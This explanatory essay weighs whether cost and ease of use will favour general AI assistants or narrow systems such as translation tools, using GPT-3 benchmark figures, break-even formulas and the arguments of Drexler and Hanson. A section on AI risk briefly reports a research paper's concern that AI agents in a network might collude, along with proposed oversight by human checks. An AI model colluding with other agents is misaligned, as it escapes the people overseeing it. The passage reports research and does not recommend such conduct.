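# Will general or narrow AI systems be adopted? The argument from cost and ease of use

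## General and narrow AI systems, and what is being forecast

Narrow AI systems do one kind of job, and general systems do many. A firm that receives letters from customers abroad can use either. With a translation system, a clerk pastes in a letter, picks the two languages and gets a translation. With a general assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude, the clerk pastes in the same letter and asks in plain words for a translation, and can then ask for a summary of the complaint, a polite refusal and a table of the month's refund requests. The translation system can't make the table, but it has features that matter to people who translate every day. In DeepL's translation software, for example, a firm can enter "Kundenkonto" in a glossary as the German for "customer account", and the software can apply that entry in later translations.

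Such choices, made for every job that AI can do, will together produce an economy of many narrow systems, one served by a few general systems, or a mixture. The forecast is that cost and ease of use will determine which.

### Narrow and general as a matter of degree

A narrow (or specialised) system is built or tuned to do one task or work in one field. A general system does many kinds of task, including some its maker never prepared it for. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical way to tell them apart. After a small change in the context or the task, a narrow system typically needs a person to reprogram or reconfigure it. For example, a chess program can't play draughts until a programmer changes it.

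Most AI systems fall between narrow and general. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade generality in five steps. AlphaGo, which plays only the board game Go, gets the lowest grade. A Waymo self-driving car gets the second, because driving combines several related tasks. ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both since replaced, get the third, because they work across fields that call on different abilities. The fourth grade requires handling most fields of human thought, and the fifth requires handling all of them. The scale responds to an influential earlier scheme by Morris and colleagues, which, as *Defining AI Agents* (2026) recounts, had only two levels of breadth.

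Any such grade depends on how one counts tasks. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) shows that a system can look general or narrow depending on how it is described. Software described by the setting where people use it, such as "social media", looks very general, but by that standard basic encryption code looks even more general. A chatbot described by the operation it performs, predicting the next fragment of text, looks narrow. The paper instead counts the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform, and notes that this is not fully rigorous. Lawmakers have the same problem, as *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) points out, because a legal line between general and narrow systems depends on what counts as a "distinct task". It is unclear, for example, whether translating from Polish is a different task from translating from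 German. For a buyer, counting possible requests works well enough, because the clerk can ask the translation system for very few things and the assistant for a great many.

Regulators have still had to define general-purpose AI. Under a rule of thumb in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps by a computer) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The guidelines make exceptions for models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, so a model that only transcribes speech would not count even if its training took ten times that much computing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, uses a different definition. It counts AlphaFold 3, which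 predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose because researchers can adapt models of that sort to several other problems in biology. The Commission's rule of thumb would exclude such a model because it generates neither language nor pictures.

### How developers make a model, and how customers pay for it

A model is the trained core of an AI system. Developers make a general model by pre-training it on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound until it has learned patterns that hold across them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training on examples from one task or field, such as a large set of radiological images. It uses far less computing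 than pre-training but a good deal of human labour. Developers can also use distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate the answers of a larger one. Some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples.

Running a model, which engineers call inference, is a separate expense that recurs with every use. Companies that sell access to general language models usually charge for each token, roughly a short word or part of a longer one, in both the customer's request and the answer. A firm that has an assistant translate a letter from German to English therefore pays for both texts. Models that write out intermediate steps before answering use more computing per request. In its advertising to firms that use general assistants, DeepL says they will pay only for the source text, but which service costs less also depends on the price per unit.

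### Training, deployment and interface

A model becomes a product when a developer joins it to other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which is a model, and ChatGPT, which is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other software. A product can therefore be general or narrow at three levels: the data its developer trained the model on, the range of things the deployed system will do, and the interface the user sees.

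An AI system is often general at one level and narrow at another. In December 2025 Google began using Gemini, its general model, in Google Translate, an app that does little besides translating. Yao (2025), in *Bringing state-of-the-art Gemini translation capabilities to Google Translate*, illustrates the improvement with the idiom "stealing my thunder", which a word-for-word translation garbles and which Gemini can interpret from its context. The change started in the United States and India, for translation between English and nearly 20 other languages. Here a broadly trained model runs a narrow product. The same is true of a customer-service chatbot that one company builds on another company's general model.

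OpenAI's ChatGPT Translate is harder to classify because it has a narrow interface but puts a general system one click away. eWeek's *OpenAI Quietly Rolls Out ChatGPT Translate to Take on Google* (2026) describes a web page with two text boxes side by side and language menus, much like other translation sites. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly launches ChatGPT Translate* notes that asking for a more businesslike tone opens the ordinary ChatGPT. It is less clear which model produces the translations on the page itself, since Slator's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Translate* reports that OpenAI had not confirmed this at launch.

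The reverse mismatch can also occur, where a general interface relies on a narrow system. DeepL offers a connector for Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, so a clerk can type "Translate this email into German and French with a formal tone" into a general assistant and get DeepL's translation back.

A single system can also have broad knowledge but a narrow function. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) imagines a translator that knows history, chemistry and human motives, because all of these improve its translations, but whose only function is to take in one string of characters and return another.

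A forecast about adoption should classify an AI system as general or narrow by what people can ask the deployed system to do. On that basis, Google Translate is a narrow system, even though it has a general model inside. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) instead counted any system with a general-purpose model inside as general-purpose, a rule under which Google Translate became general-purpose in December 2025. That rule makes sense for tracing risks back to their source, but it hides the differences between the systems a buyer is choosing from.

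### Four arrangements

Combining the levels gives four arrangements that a society could end up with, singly or in some mixture.

| Arrangement | Training | Deployed system | What the clerk sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separately trained narrow models | One task or field | Narrow | A translation app |
| Narrow systems tuned from a general model | Broad, then examples from one task | Narrow | A translation app |
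| A general system that calls narrow tools | Broad for the assistant, any kind for the tools | General, with narrow parts | A chat window |
| One general system for nearly everything | Broad | General | A chat window |

AlphaGo is a clear example of separate training because it learned from professional games of Go and from playing against itself. Translation now has fewer clear examples. DeepL describes its model as a specialised language model built on years of its own translation data, which puts it in or near the first row.

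Google's *TranslateGemma*, a translation system, belongs in the second row. Google took Gemma 3, a general model that anyone can download, and trained it further in two stages. The first stage used pairs of matching texts in different languages, some translated by people and some by Gemini, so it was partly distillation. In the second, automatic scorers rated the model's translations, and training pushed it towards the higher-rated ones. TranslateGemma comes in three sizes, the smallest meant for phones. It kept some of Gemma 3's general abilities, including reading text inside images, although Google did not tune it for that.

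DeepL's connector is an example of the third row. According to DeepL's documentation, when a clerk wants a whole document translated, the assistant arranges the upload, checks on progress and returns the finished file. The document goes straight to DeepL and never passes through the assistant's model. In the fourth row, the assistant does the translation itself, as it would write the summary or make the table.

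### Why people who study AI risk ask the question

Most methods for making AI safe focus on a single system. The developer trains it on human feedback, tests it before release, monitors its reasoning and holds it back if something looks wrong. These methods suit a world with a few very general systems, because overseers know which systems to check, but a fault in one system could affect every job it does.

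A world of many bounded systems poses a different problem. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, gives the example of a financial report. One AI agent (a system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools on its own) coordinates the work. A second finds company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth runs the analysis. None of them could produce the report alone, so testing them one at a time would miss what the group can do. The paper suggests that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first appear as a patchwork of this kind, with no clear moment of arrival. Agents in such a network might collude or fail to coordinate, and after an accident it could be hard to tell which was responsible. The paper compares oversight to governing a system of many parts, and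 proposes confining agents to controlled markets where people check their outputs before these affect the outside world. The patchwork is a hypothesis, and the safeguards are a framework for future networks of agents.

Drexler, whom the paper cites as a forerunner, finds the same picture more reassuring. The systems he describes do bounded tasks with bounded resources, and people make the important decisions by choosing among options the systems offer. The disagreement is over whether limiting each part also limits the whole network. Drexler's translation system makes no plans that could go wrong, but a network can contain a thousand such systems along with an agent that does make plans.

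When a company tunes a general model into a narrow system, oversight is divided between that company and the builder of the original model. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that the builder need not know what anyone will later tune the model for. The company that tunes it knows the purpose but may know little about the original training. European law addresses this by requiring makers of general models to document them for the companies that build on them. If training used more than 10²⁵ operations, the law presumes that the model poses wider risks and also requires evaluations, reports of serious incidents and protection against cyberattack. These duties would cover little of the AI in use if separately trained narrow models took over most jobs. If most narrow products were instead tuned from a few general models, the duties would apply to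 those models, where any flaw shared by the products would originate.

### The premise under test

In a 2020 forum post, a writer proposed answering the question by comparing costs. The premise is that society will tend to adopt whichever kind of system is cheaper to develop and use for the value it gives, with ease of use counted as part of that value. A firm that needs letters translated could then choose a general assistant that costs more per letter, provided it saved the clerk enough trouble. If the firm had enough letters to send, it could instead choose a translation system that is cheaper per letter but has a clumsier interface. The premise is about what people will choose, so it could fail even where everyone agrees on the costs. For example, a firm may keep the more expensive system because its contract has two years to run or because its lawyers trust the supplier.

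People who broadly accept the premise disagree about the outcome. Advocates of specialisation, such as Drexler, who pictures advanced AI as a collection of services, expect many task-focused systems to do the work because each can do its own job better or more cheaply. Advocates of generality expect a few general systems to do most of the work, because their makers can spread the cost of building them over every task and their users have only one tool to learn. Others expect specialised systems to do the work, but think companies will make them from general models. The assistant that sends letters to DeepL is hard to count as evidence for one forecast over another, because the firm has adopted both a general system and a narrow one for the same letter, and may be paying for both.

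## How to compare the cost of one general system with many narrow ones

*Does generality pay?* (Eevee, 2020), a forum post, suggested comparing the cost of a suite of narrow systems with the cost of a single general system that does all the same jobs equally well. The post responded to a podcast interview with Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI policy. Garfinkel had given some reasons why AI systems might stay specialised. For example, programmers find it easier to make separate systems that each play one Atari game well than a single system that plays every Atari game well.

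The jobs have to be representative, just as a price index has to include the goods people buy. Otherwise the choice of jobs would decide the result. Eevee also gave the general system some credit for taking requests in ordinary English.

### The GPT-3 test

Eevee proposed GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had described in May 2020, as a test case. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next piece of text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-3 could, without fine-tuning, do jobs that normally needed a system of their own. In the main version of the test, they showed it some worked examples of a job, typically 10 to 100, and then gave it a new case. They reported the best published scores beside GPT-3's, so the paper allows a fairly good comparison of competence.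 Eevee suggested adding up what the systems with those best scores had cost to produce and comparing the total with the cost of GPT-3.

The table gives nine of the results, on a scale that runs to 100, where higher is better. The translation scores measure how closely the wording matches a human translation, and good systems of the time reached only about 40.

| Test | Best earlier system | GPT-3 with a few examples |
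|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA (supply the last word of a passage) | 68.0 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA (general-knowledge questions) | 68.0 | 71.2 |
| PIQA (common sense about physical objects) | 79.4 | 82.8 |
| Translation, German to English | 40.2 | 40.6 |
| Translation, English to German | 41.2 | 29.7 |
| CoQA (a conversation about a passage) | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| SuperGLUE (eight language tasks) | 89.0 | 71.8 |
| ARC Challenge (school science questions) | 78.5 | 51.5 |
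| DROP (questions about a passage that need arithmetic) | 89.1 | 36.5 |

The paper allows 28 such comparisons, if SuperGLUE counts as one test and each direction of translation counts separately. GPT-3 led in five, but most of those are weak evidence that a general system could beat narrow ones. Brown and colleagues doubted that the earlier scores for translating French and German into English were the best available. On PIQA, 29% of the questions may have overlapped with GPT-3's training text, and its score on the rest was three points lower, a drop nearly as large as its lead. The earlier record on LAMBADA belonged to Turing-NLG, a smaller general language model. The result on TriviaQA is stronger evidence, because GPT-3 beat a system fine-tuned for answering questions and equipped with an index of 21 million documents.

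GPT-3 was therefore less competent than its best rivals, so a comparison with weaker ones is fairer. On SuperGLUE's eight tasks, GPT-3 scored 71.8, slightly better than the 69.0 of BERT-Large, a much smaller Google model that researchers had fine-tuned for those tasks.

The next step is to estimate the cost of each side of that match. For GPT-3 there are only estimates, because AI companies don't disclose precise training costs (Meyer, 2024, *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*). Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, calculated for the cloud company Lambda that the training would take a single graphics chip 355 years and cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price. Estimates of this kind could be several times too high or too low, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023).

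Li's figure also covers only the computing for one training run. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the full development cost of four models, including GPT-3, and puts research staff at 29% to 49% of the total. If $4.6 million covered all the computing, staff at that share would bring the total to $6.5 million to $9 million, and experiments before the final run would add more. However, cloud prices probably overstate the cost of computing, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them on private terms.

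Cost figures for narrow systems are scarcer. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019) estimates the cost of training several successful language models. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (Sharir, Peleg and Shoham, 2020) gives list prices for training BERT models. According to *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), these range from $50,000 to $1.6 million for a full training, depending on the model's size.

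The comparison depends on how many times we count the cost of training BERT. BERT is itself a general model, which Google pre-trained once and other people can copy and fine-tune. If we count a full training run for each of the eight SuperGLUE tasks, the suite costs between $400,000 and $12.8 million, a range that includes GPT-3's $4.6 million. If all eight tasks share one pre-training run, the suite costs at most $1.6 million plus the fine-tuning, so it looks cheaper than GPT-3.

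Developers had built most of the systems compared with GPT-3 by fine-tuning a pre-trained model, and a single system, UnifiedQA, held the records on both the easy and the hard ARC questions. In terms of the four arrangements above, the GPT-3 test mostly compared one general system with narrow systems tuned from general models, and it included few narrow systems trained separately.

The training estimates leave out the price of labelling data, even though BERT-Large needed 125,000 labelled examples for SuperGLUE and GPT-3 needed only 256. Sharir and colleagues leave the cost of running the models for a separate discussion. Brown and colleagues report that generating 100 pages of text with GPT-3 took about 0.4 kilowatt-hours of electricity, which costs a few cents. But they also call models of this size expensive and inconvenient to run, and they give no comparable figure for the narrow systems.

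So nobody could finish the test from the public record. The answer would now be only of historical interest, because OpenAI replaced GPT-3 long ago. A new test would need new scores and costs for both the general system and the narrow ones.

### Adding up the two sides

A comparison also needs to account for how often people will use each system, which benchmarks don't measure. LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, counts as much as German translation in the GPT-3 results, although firms buy a lot of translation and have no use for a service that guesses last words.

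Take a basket of tasks and number them. For task i, let Bᵢ be the build cost of a narrow system and Aᵢ its adoption cost, which is what users spend to find, connect, learn and maintain it. Let nᵢ be the number of uses and rᵢ the running cost of each use. The cost of the narrow suite is

Σᵢ (Bᵢ + Aᵢ + nᵢ × rᵢ)

where Σᵢ means adding up over all the tasks. The general system has one build cost B and one adoption cost A for the whole basket. It also needs a set-up cost Sᵢ for each task, to write instructions and check the answers, and each use costs gᵢ. The cost of the general system is

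B + A + Σᵢ (Sᵢ + nᵢ × gᵢ)

The general system's advantage is that B and A appear only once, however many tasks are in the basket. Economists call such savings economies of scope. But the general system usually costs more per use, because a general model tends to be much larger. GPT-3 had nearly 500 times as many parameters as RoBERTa-Large, which, after fine-tuning, did about as well on one of the common-sense tests. A computer has to do arithmetic with all of GPT-3's parameters for every token.

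The set-up cost Sᵢ may be larger than it looks. *The last mile problem in AI*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, finds that firms using ready-made general models for computer vision (software that interprets images) still have to customise them for each use, which raises the cost substantially. If Sᵢ comes close to Bᵢ + Aᵢ, a general system saves little compared with narrow ones.

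### Break-even volume

Few buyers choose between whole baskets. A firm that already has a general assistant usually decides about one task at a time, and it bears the assistant's shared costs whatever it decides, so B and A drop out. For task i, the narrow system then costs Bᵢ + Aᵢ + nᵢ × rᵢ and the general system costs Sᵢ + nᵢ × gᵢ. The two are equal when

nᵢ = (Bᵢ + Aᵢ − Sᵢ) / (gᵢ − rᵢ)

This is the break-even volume. The numerator is how much more it costs to build and adopt the narrow system than to set up the general one. The denominator is what the narrow system saves on each use. Above the break-even volume the narrow system is cheaper, and below it the general system is. If the general system costs no more per use, the narrow one never breaks even, because there are no savings to offset its extra cost.

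Brookings uses the same reasoning to compare a vision system with human workers, and calls the result "minimum viable scale". In its example, a small bakery has five bakers who each earn $48,000 a year and spend about 6% of their working time checking the quality of ingredients. A system that took over the checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. An industrial bakery has enough checking to do that the system could pay for itself.

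A supplier can spread the cost of building a system over all its customers, so the volume that matters may be the supplier's total. Brookings estimates that automation is cost-effective for 23% of the work that vision systems could do, measured by pay. That share could rise to as much as 88% if suppliers served whole industries and kept their prices competitive. No ordinary firm sends enough letters to justify building a translation system, but DeepL can build one for all its customers. Each customer then bears only the price and the cost of adopting it.

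Suppose, using invented numbers, that building and adopting a narrow translation system costs $60,000 more than setting up a general assistant to translate. Each translation costs 1.0 cent with the assistant and 0.2 cent with the narrow system, a saving of 0.8 cent. The narrow system breaks even after $60,000 divided by $0.008, or 7.5 million translations.

If the assistant's cost falls to 0.4 cent per use, the narrow system saves only 0.2 cent per use, and the break-even volume rises to 30 million uses. A 60% fall in the assistant's cost has quadrupled the volume that the narrow system needs. This happens because the break-even volume depends on the gap between the two running costs, which shrinks by a larger percentage than the assistant's cost does and disappears when that cost reaches 0.2 cent.

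The assistant's cost can also fall after a firm has paid for a narrow system. Suppose the firm makes 5 million translations a year. At the original costs, the narrow system saves $40,000 a year and recovers its $60,000 cost in a year and a half. If the assistant's cost drops to 0.4 cent per translation at the end of the first year, the narrow system then saves only $10,000 a year and takes three years in total to break even. A firm that had to replace the narrow system after two years would lose money on it.

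### Adding quality

So far the two systems do equally good work. When they don't, the better one saves money elsewhere, for instance in the time the clerk spends correcting mistakes. Let qᵢ be the value of the narrow system's better work on each use, with a minus sign if the general system does better. The break-even volume becomes

nᵢ = (Bᵢ + Aᵢ − Sᵢ) / (gᵢ − rᵢ + qᵢ)

At the original costs, if the narrow system makes fewer errors and this saves 0.5 cent per translation, each use of it is worth 1.3 cents more to the firm than each use of the assistant, and the break-even volume falls to about 4.6 million translations. If the assistant makes fewer errors instead and saves 0.5 cent, the narrow system's advantage is only 0.3 cent and the break-even volume rises to 20 million. If the assistant's better work is worth more than 0.8 cent per translation, the narrow system never breaks even.

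With this term, the comparison covers the value of the work as well as its cost. Value can be compared with cost as a ratio or as a difference, and the two measures can favor different systems. Suppose one system costs 0.1 cent per letter and does work worth 1 cent, while another costs 1 cent and does work worth 5 cents. The cheaper system produces ten times its cost in value, and the other only five times. But a firm with a fixed number of letters gains 0.9 cent on each from the cheaper system and 4 cents from the other, so it should buy the more expensive one. The formula uses the difference, which suits a buyer who knows how much work there is to do. The ratio matters more to a buyer with a fixed budget and more work than the budget can cover.

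### Counting tasks, uses and spending

Most economies probably have a few very common tasks and many rare ones. To see how this affects the forecast, suppose there are 104 tasks. One has 100 million uses, three have 10 million each and a hundred have 100,000 each, for a total of 140 million uses. Each narrow system costs an extra $60,000. Each use costs 0.2 cents on a narrow system and 1.0 cent on the general one, and both do the work equally well. These numbers are also invented.

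With a break-even volume of 7.5 million uses, the general system is cheaper for the hundred small tasks, and narrow systems are cheaper for the largest task and the three medium ones. Those four tasks are only about 4% of the 104 tasks, but they account for 93% of the uses (130 million of 140 million). The firms spend $240,000 on the extra costs of the four narrow systems, $260,000 on running them, and $100,000 on using the general system, so 83% of the spending goes to narrow systems. These spending figures leave out the general system's shared costs and treat the set-up cost for each task as zero.

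| General system's cost per use | Break-even volume | Narrow share of tasks | Narrow share of uses | Narrow share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 cent | 7.5 million | 4% | 93% | 83% |
| 0.4 cent | 30 million | 1% | 71% | 62% |
| 0.2 cent | None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A society could use general AI for almost every kind of task and still use narrow AI for most individual uses. A forecast that "general systems will be adopted" therefore can't be checked until the forecaster specifies whether to count tasks or uses.

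Eevee's original comparison sets a complete narrow suite against a single general system, which leaves out mixtures of the two that can be cheaper than either. With the same numbers, using the general system for everything would cost $1.4 million plus its shared costs. A narrow system for every task would cost $6.52 million, because each of the hundred small tasks needs an extra $60,000. Of these two options, the general system is cheaper if its shared costs are below $5.12 million. But using narrow systems for the four larger tasks and the general system for the rest would cost $600,000 plus the same shared costs. That is $800,000 less than using the general system for everything, and it is also less than the full narrow suite if the shared costs are below $5.92 million.

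The result also depends on how people divide work into tasks. Suppose the hundred small tasks are translations for a hundred different trades, and one translation system could handle all of them for the same extra $60,000. Their combined volume is 10 million, which is above the break-even volume, so the narrow system is now cheaper for them too. Lawmakers have the same problem with the "distinct task", but the translation system costs the same however its tasks are counted. It's therefore safer to group the tasks that one system can do without extra building, and then count the uses of the whole group.

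### Where the comparison breaks down

The assumption of equal competence rarely holds. The Brookings article also makes it, by setting the threshold for adoption at the point where a vision system is as accurate as the workers it would replace. It justifies this by arguing that developers can reach almost any level of accuracy if they spend enough on data and computing. A gap in quality can then be treated as a gap in cost. In principle, one could estimate what it would have cost to raise GPT-3's score on DROP from 36.5 to the best narrow system's 89.1, and add that to the cost of the general system, but in 2020 nobody could have said what the figure was.

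The alternative is to use the quality term to put a price on the difference. This is hard to do from benchmark scores. The best narrow system scored 41.2 for translating English into German and GPT-3 scored 29.7, but there is no fixed rate for converting those 11.5 points into cents per letter. The value of better quality also varies within a single task. A rough translation is good enough for a clerk who only wants to know what a customer is complaining about, but a mistake in a contract could cost thousands of dollars. So a firm might sensibly use the general assistant to translate incoming letters and a narrow system to translate contracts.

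The prices buyers see can also differ from suppliers' costs. A supplier may charge less than its costs for a while to win customers, or much more if it has few competitors. Brookings expects services that spread high build costs over many customers to become natural monopolies in some industries, which is why its 88% depends on prices staying competitive. If a firm pays a flat monthly fee for a general assistant, translating one more letter costs it nothing, so a narrow system that charges for each letter can't save it money per use. The narrow system would have to win on quality, even if it used far less computing and cost society much less.

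A supplier that wants to recover its build cost has to include some of it in the price of each use, so taking a general system's price as its running cost and then adding a share of the training cost counts that share twice. The formulas work either with costs throughout, which compares the options for society, or with prices throughout, which predicts what a buyer will do. Eevee's premise is about adoption, so prices are the better guide in the short run, but costs matter more in the long run because suppliers can't sell below cost forever.

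Money that a developer has already spent shouldn't affect its next decision. Once OpenAI had trained GPT-3, the $4.6 million was gone whether or not anyone used the model, and OpenAI could gain from any sale priced above the running cost. Comparing what GPT-3 and its rivals cost to build shows which approach was cheaper to develop, but not which system a buyer should have picked in July 2020, when all of them already existed. Build costs matter again when a developer decides whether to train a successor. Brown and colleagues argue that a large model's training cost should be spread over everything people do with it during its lifetime, which is the right way to treat that cost before training starts.

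The same rule favors keeping narrow systems that firms have already installed. Suppose a firm has spent its extra $60,000 and now pays $10,000 a year to maintain the translation system. At the original costs, the system is worth keeping if it is used at least 1.25 million times a year, so a firm that would not build it today may keep it for years. Firms can therefore switch to general systems long after those become cheaper for a new buyer.

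The most serious difficulty is that firms often don't know in advance what tasks they will have. The formulas take the list of tasks and the number of uses as given, but a firm has to pay for a narrow system before using it. Brown and colleagues give this as a reason for building GPT-3, noting that useful language tasks range from correcting grammar to critiquing a short story and that it is difficult to collect a large set of labelled examples for each new one.

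A firm can include uncertainty about demand in the break-even calculation. Suppose it thinks a new task is equally likely to bring 10 million uses or none. A narrow system would save $80,000 in running costs if the task takes off, so the average saving is $40,000, which doesn't cover the system's extra cost of $60,000. The firm would lose $20,000 on average by building it at once, even though 10 million uses is above the break-even volume. It could instead use the general system for the first million uses and build the narrow one only if the task takes off. Waiting gives up $8,000 of the savings, but the narrow system then saves $72,000 on the remaining 9 million uses, leaving $12,000 after its extra cost. Since the task takes off half the time, the firm gains $6,000 on average compared with staying on the general system.

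## The case that specialised systems will be adopted

In the *80,000 Hours* podcast interview that prompted Eevee's post, Garfinkel said that "specialized systems often outperform general ones" and are often easier to make. He thought this might be part of a wider pattern, since cells become more specialised in larger organisms and workers' skills become more specialised as an economy grows more complex.

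Garfinkel mentions in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that he recorded the interview about a year before its release, so his remarks, including his AI example of the Atari games, describe AI research before GPT-3.

The comparisons with cells and workers are not out of date, but they support the forecast less directly than they seem to. Nearly every cell in a body carries the same full set of genes and uses only some of them, so specialised cells look more like products tuned from one general model than like models trained separately. Workers specialise partly because learning a trade takes years. Drexler points out that AI systems don't have this limit, because developers can copy what one system has learned to others. Once a model has learned both chemistry and bookkeeping, every copy knows both. The argument from workers' skills therefore has to rest mainly on running costs, which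 can still be lower for a narrow system because it stores less knowledge.

### Drexler's argument from services

Drexler gives the fullest version of the case. He begins by saying that buyers want services from AI, such as driving a car or designing a spacecraft. He writes that the practical concerns are the scope, quality and reliability of these services and "the ease or difficulty of acquiring them" in time, cost and human effort. This is very close to Eevee's premise.

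Drexler then observes that the services have little in common, and that none needs every ability an AI system could have. But people will keep wanting new services, so something has to supply new abilities. Many writers on advanced AI have assumed that this would be a single general agent that teaches itself whatever it needs. Drexler instead argues that the process of AI research could supply them. This process includes tasks such as searching for a good network design, assembling training data and testing the result, and developers have already automated parts of it. If they automated all of it, the development systems together could produce a system for any job people asked for.

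Suppose a manufacturer wants to sort warranty claims. A manager describes the job, and the development systems propose a design, collect examples, train a claims sorter and test it. The sorter learns only this job, and the development systems don't sort claims themselves. The whole arrangement can take on new jobs, while each product in it can stay narrow.

In the section of his report titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler considers two reasons for expecting someone to build a general agent that improves itself. The first is that self-improving AI might almost unavoidably produce one. He replies that AI systems can improve AI technology without modifying themselves, just as engineers improve engines. The second is that such an agent would be too valuable not to build. He replies that it would be easier to use the same technology to build a separate service for each thing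 people would want the agent to do. With separate services, developers can also test each component, reuse the reliable ones and have independently built systems check each other's work.

Drexler argues against a self-modifying agent that pursues broad goals of its own, not against an assistant that answers a clerk's requests. One of his services coordinates all the others behind a seamless interface, and he says the "C" in "comprehensive AI services" is effectively equivalent to the "G" in AGI. A clerk in Drexler's world might therefore type every request into one chat window. That system would be general in what people can ask of it but made of narrow parts, so the popularity of general assistants doesn't refute Drexler. Testing his forecast would require finding out whether separate systems do the work behind the window.

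Drexler doesn't require narrow knowledge either, as his translator that knows history and chemistry shows. He expects developers to train specialised modules on overlapping subjects, so that a module for translating chemistry textbooks also learns from mathematical ones. This makes his position easier to defend, because a system with broad knowledge can handle an occasional reference to cricket in a business letter. But it gives up part of the cost advantage, since someone has to pay for the broad training. In translation, at least, breadth added little to the cost. Drexler reports that Google trained a single model to translate 12 language pairs, using no more parameters than a model for one pair, and that its quality was "reasonably close" to that of the best single-pair models.

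### Matching tasks to services, and filling the gaps

Thousands of narrow systems are of little use to a clerk if the clerk can't find the right one. Drexler's solution relies on a standard machine learning technique that represents each item as a list of numbers. These act as coordinates in a space with tens to thousands of dimensions, and training places similar items close together. In Google's translation model, for example, sentences with the same meaning had nearby coordinates whichever languages the model was translating between.

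Drexler proposes giving tasks and services coordinates in the same space, based on the kind of task, its subject, the form of the output and requirements such as speed. A request to translate a German contract would then be close to the services best suited to it, and software would pick one of the nearest. Drexler cites a search algorithm that could find 100 near neighbours among more than 10 million items in milliseconds. Alibaba used it to recommend products on a scale of billions of items and customers.

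Drexler pictures each service as a tile that covers part of the space of possible tasks. A broader service is a larger tile, but many small tiles can cover as much ground as a few large ones. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, a second layer of systems builds a model for the new task. The first use is slow and takes data and computing, but later uses take little of either. If the second layer can't produce a suitable model, a third layer, which is broader and uses more resources, searches for new designs.

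In the break-even formula, automatic matching would lower the adoption cost Aᵢ and automatic development would lower the build cost Bᵢ. In the invented example with 104 tasks, the general system was cheaper for the hundred small tasks, which had 100,000 uses each. If automated development cut the extra cost of a narrow system from $60,000 to $600, it would break even after 75,000 uses, and narrow systems would be cheaper for all 104 tasks. However, automated research would probably make general models cheaper to build and run too. If the general system's cost per use fell to that of the narrow systems, they would never recover even the $600.

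The matching mechanism is also less proven than its use in online shopping suggests. A shopper sees several recommendations and can ignore the bad ones, but a clerk who can't read German may not notice that the software has sent a contract to a translation service meant for casual email. Drexler presents the shared space mainly as a way of thinking about the problem, and only tentatively as a design.

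Some of Drexler's supporting evidence is out of date. When he wrote, developers used separate networks for recognising faces, classifying images and translating. He concluded, "Generality is a challenge, not a default". Developers have since built models that do several of these jobs, such as Gemma 3. Drexler reassessed his view in 2023, after large language models had spread.

Another piece of Drexler's evidence supports both sides. Google built a translation system in which a managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from thousands. During training, these networks came to specialise in different points of grammar and meaning without being assigned them. The design increased the model's capacity more than 1,000 times with little loss of computing efficiency. Drexler takes this as a sign that specialisation is useful even in a task that looks indivisible.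 But the specialists were all inside one model, and a user would have seen a single translation service. The design also reduces the extra cost of running a general model, because only a small part of the model processes each fragment.

### Firms as a guide to AI systems

The economist Robin Hanson defended Drexler's conclusion in *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) by comparing AI systems with companies. He recounts that Marx and Engels expected a single monopolist to dominate each industry, and the monopolists to merge into a few giant firms that ran everything. Most scholars today don't think firms would become that large even without regulation. Economists explain firm size partly through the choice between making something and buying it. A firm tends to make what it has to coordinate closely with its main decisions, or what it would struggle to specify in a contract, so a carmaker might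 design its own engines but buy its tyres. Where neither reason applies, smaller firms tend to be more efficient.

Hanson thinks the dispute over Drexler's report is also about how many tasks are worth combining in one "lump". Critics such as the AI safety researchers Rohin Shah and Richard Ngo expect a unified agent to outperform a collection of services. Hanson replies that people have long overestimated how easy it is to create huge firms, and that inexperienced programmers make the same mistake about large, unstructured software. He accepts that machine-learning systems have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but thinks it "a vast exaggeration" to infer that much more capable systems will have little internal structure.

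This history is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of one giant system. It is less helpful for estimating how large the lumps will be, because the make-or-buy rule also predicts large lumps wherever tasks need close coordination, and the critics believe that many tasks do. The causes may also differ, since large firms become unwieldy partly because managers can't keep track of thousands of employees, a problem that a model handling a thousand kinds of request doesn't have. A system can also have plenty of internal structure, as Hanson expects, and still be one general product to its users.

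Hanson also lists reasons why technology firms grow larger than efficiency requires, including patent pools, the fixed cost of complying with regulations, and taxes on exchanges between firms but not within them. Any of these could lead buyers to a general system even if narrow ones were cheaper to produce. For example, if compliance costs as much for a claims sorter as for a general assistant, the sorter's supplier has far fewer uses over which to spread that cost.

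### Small models inside agents

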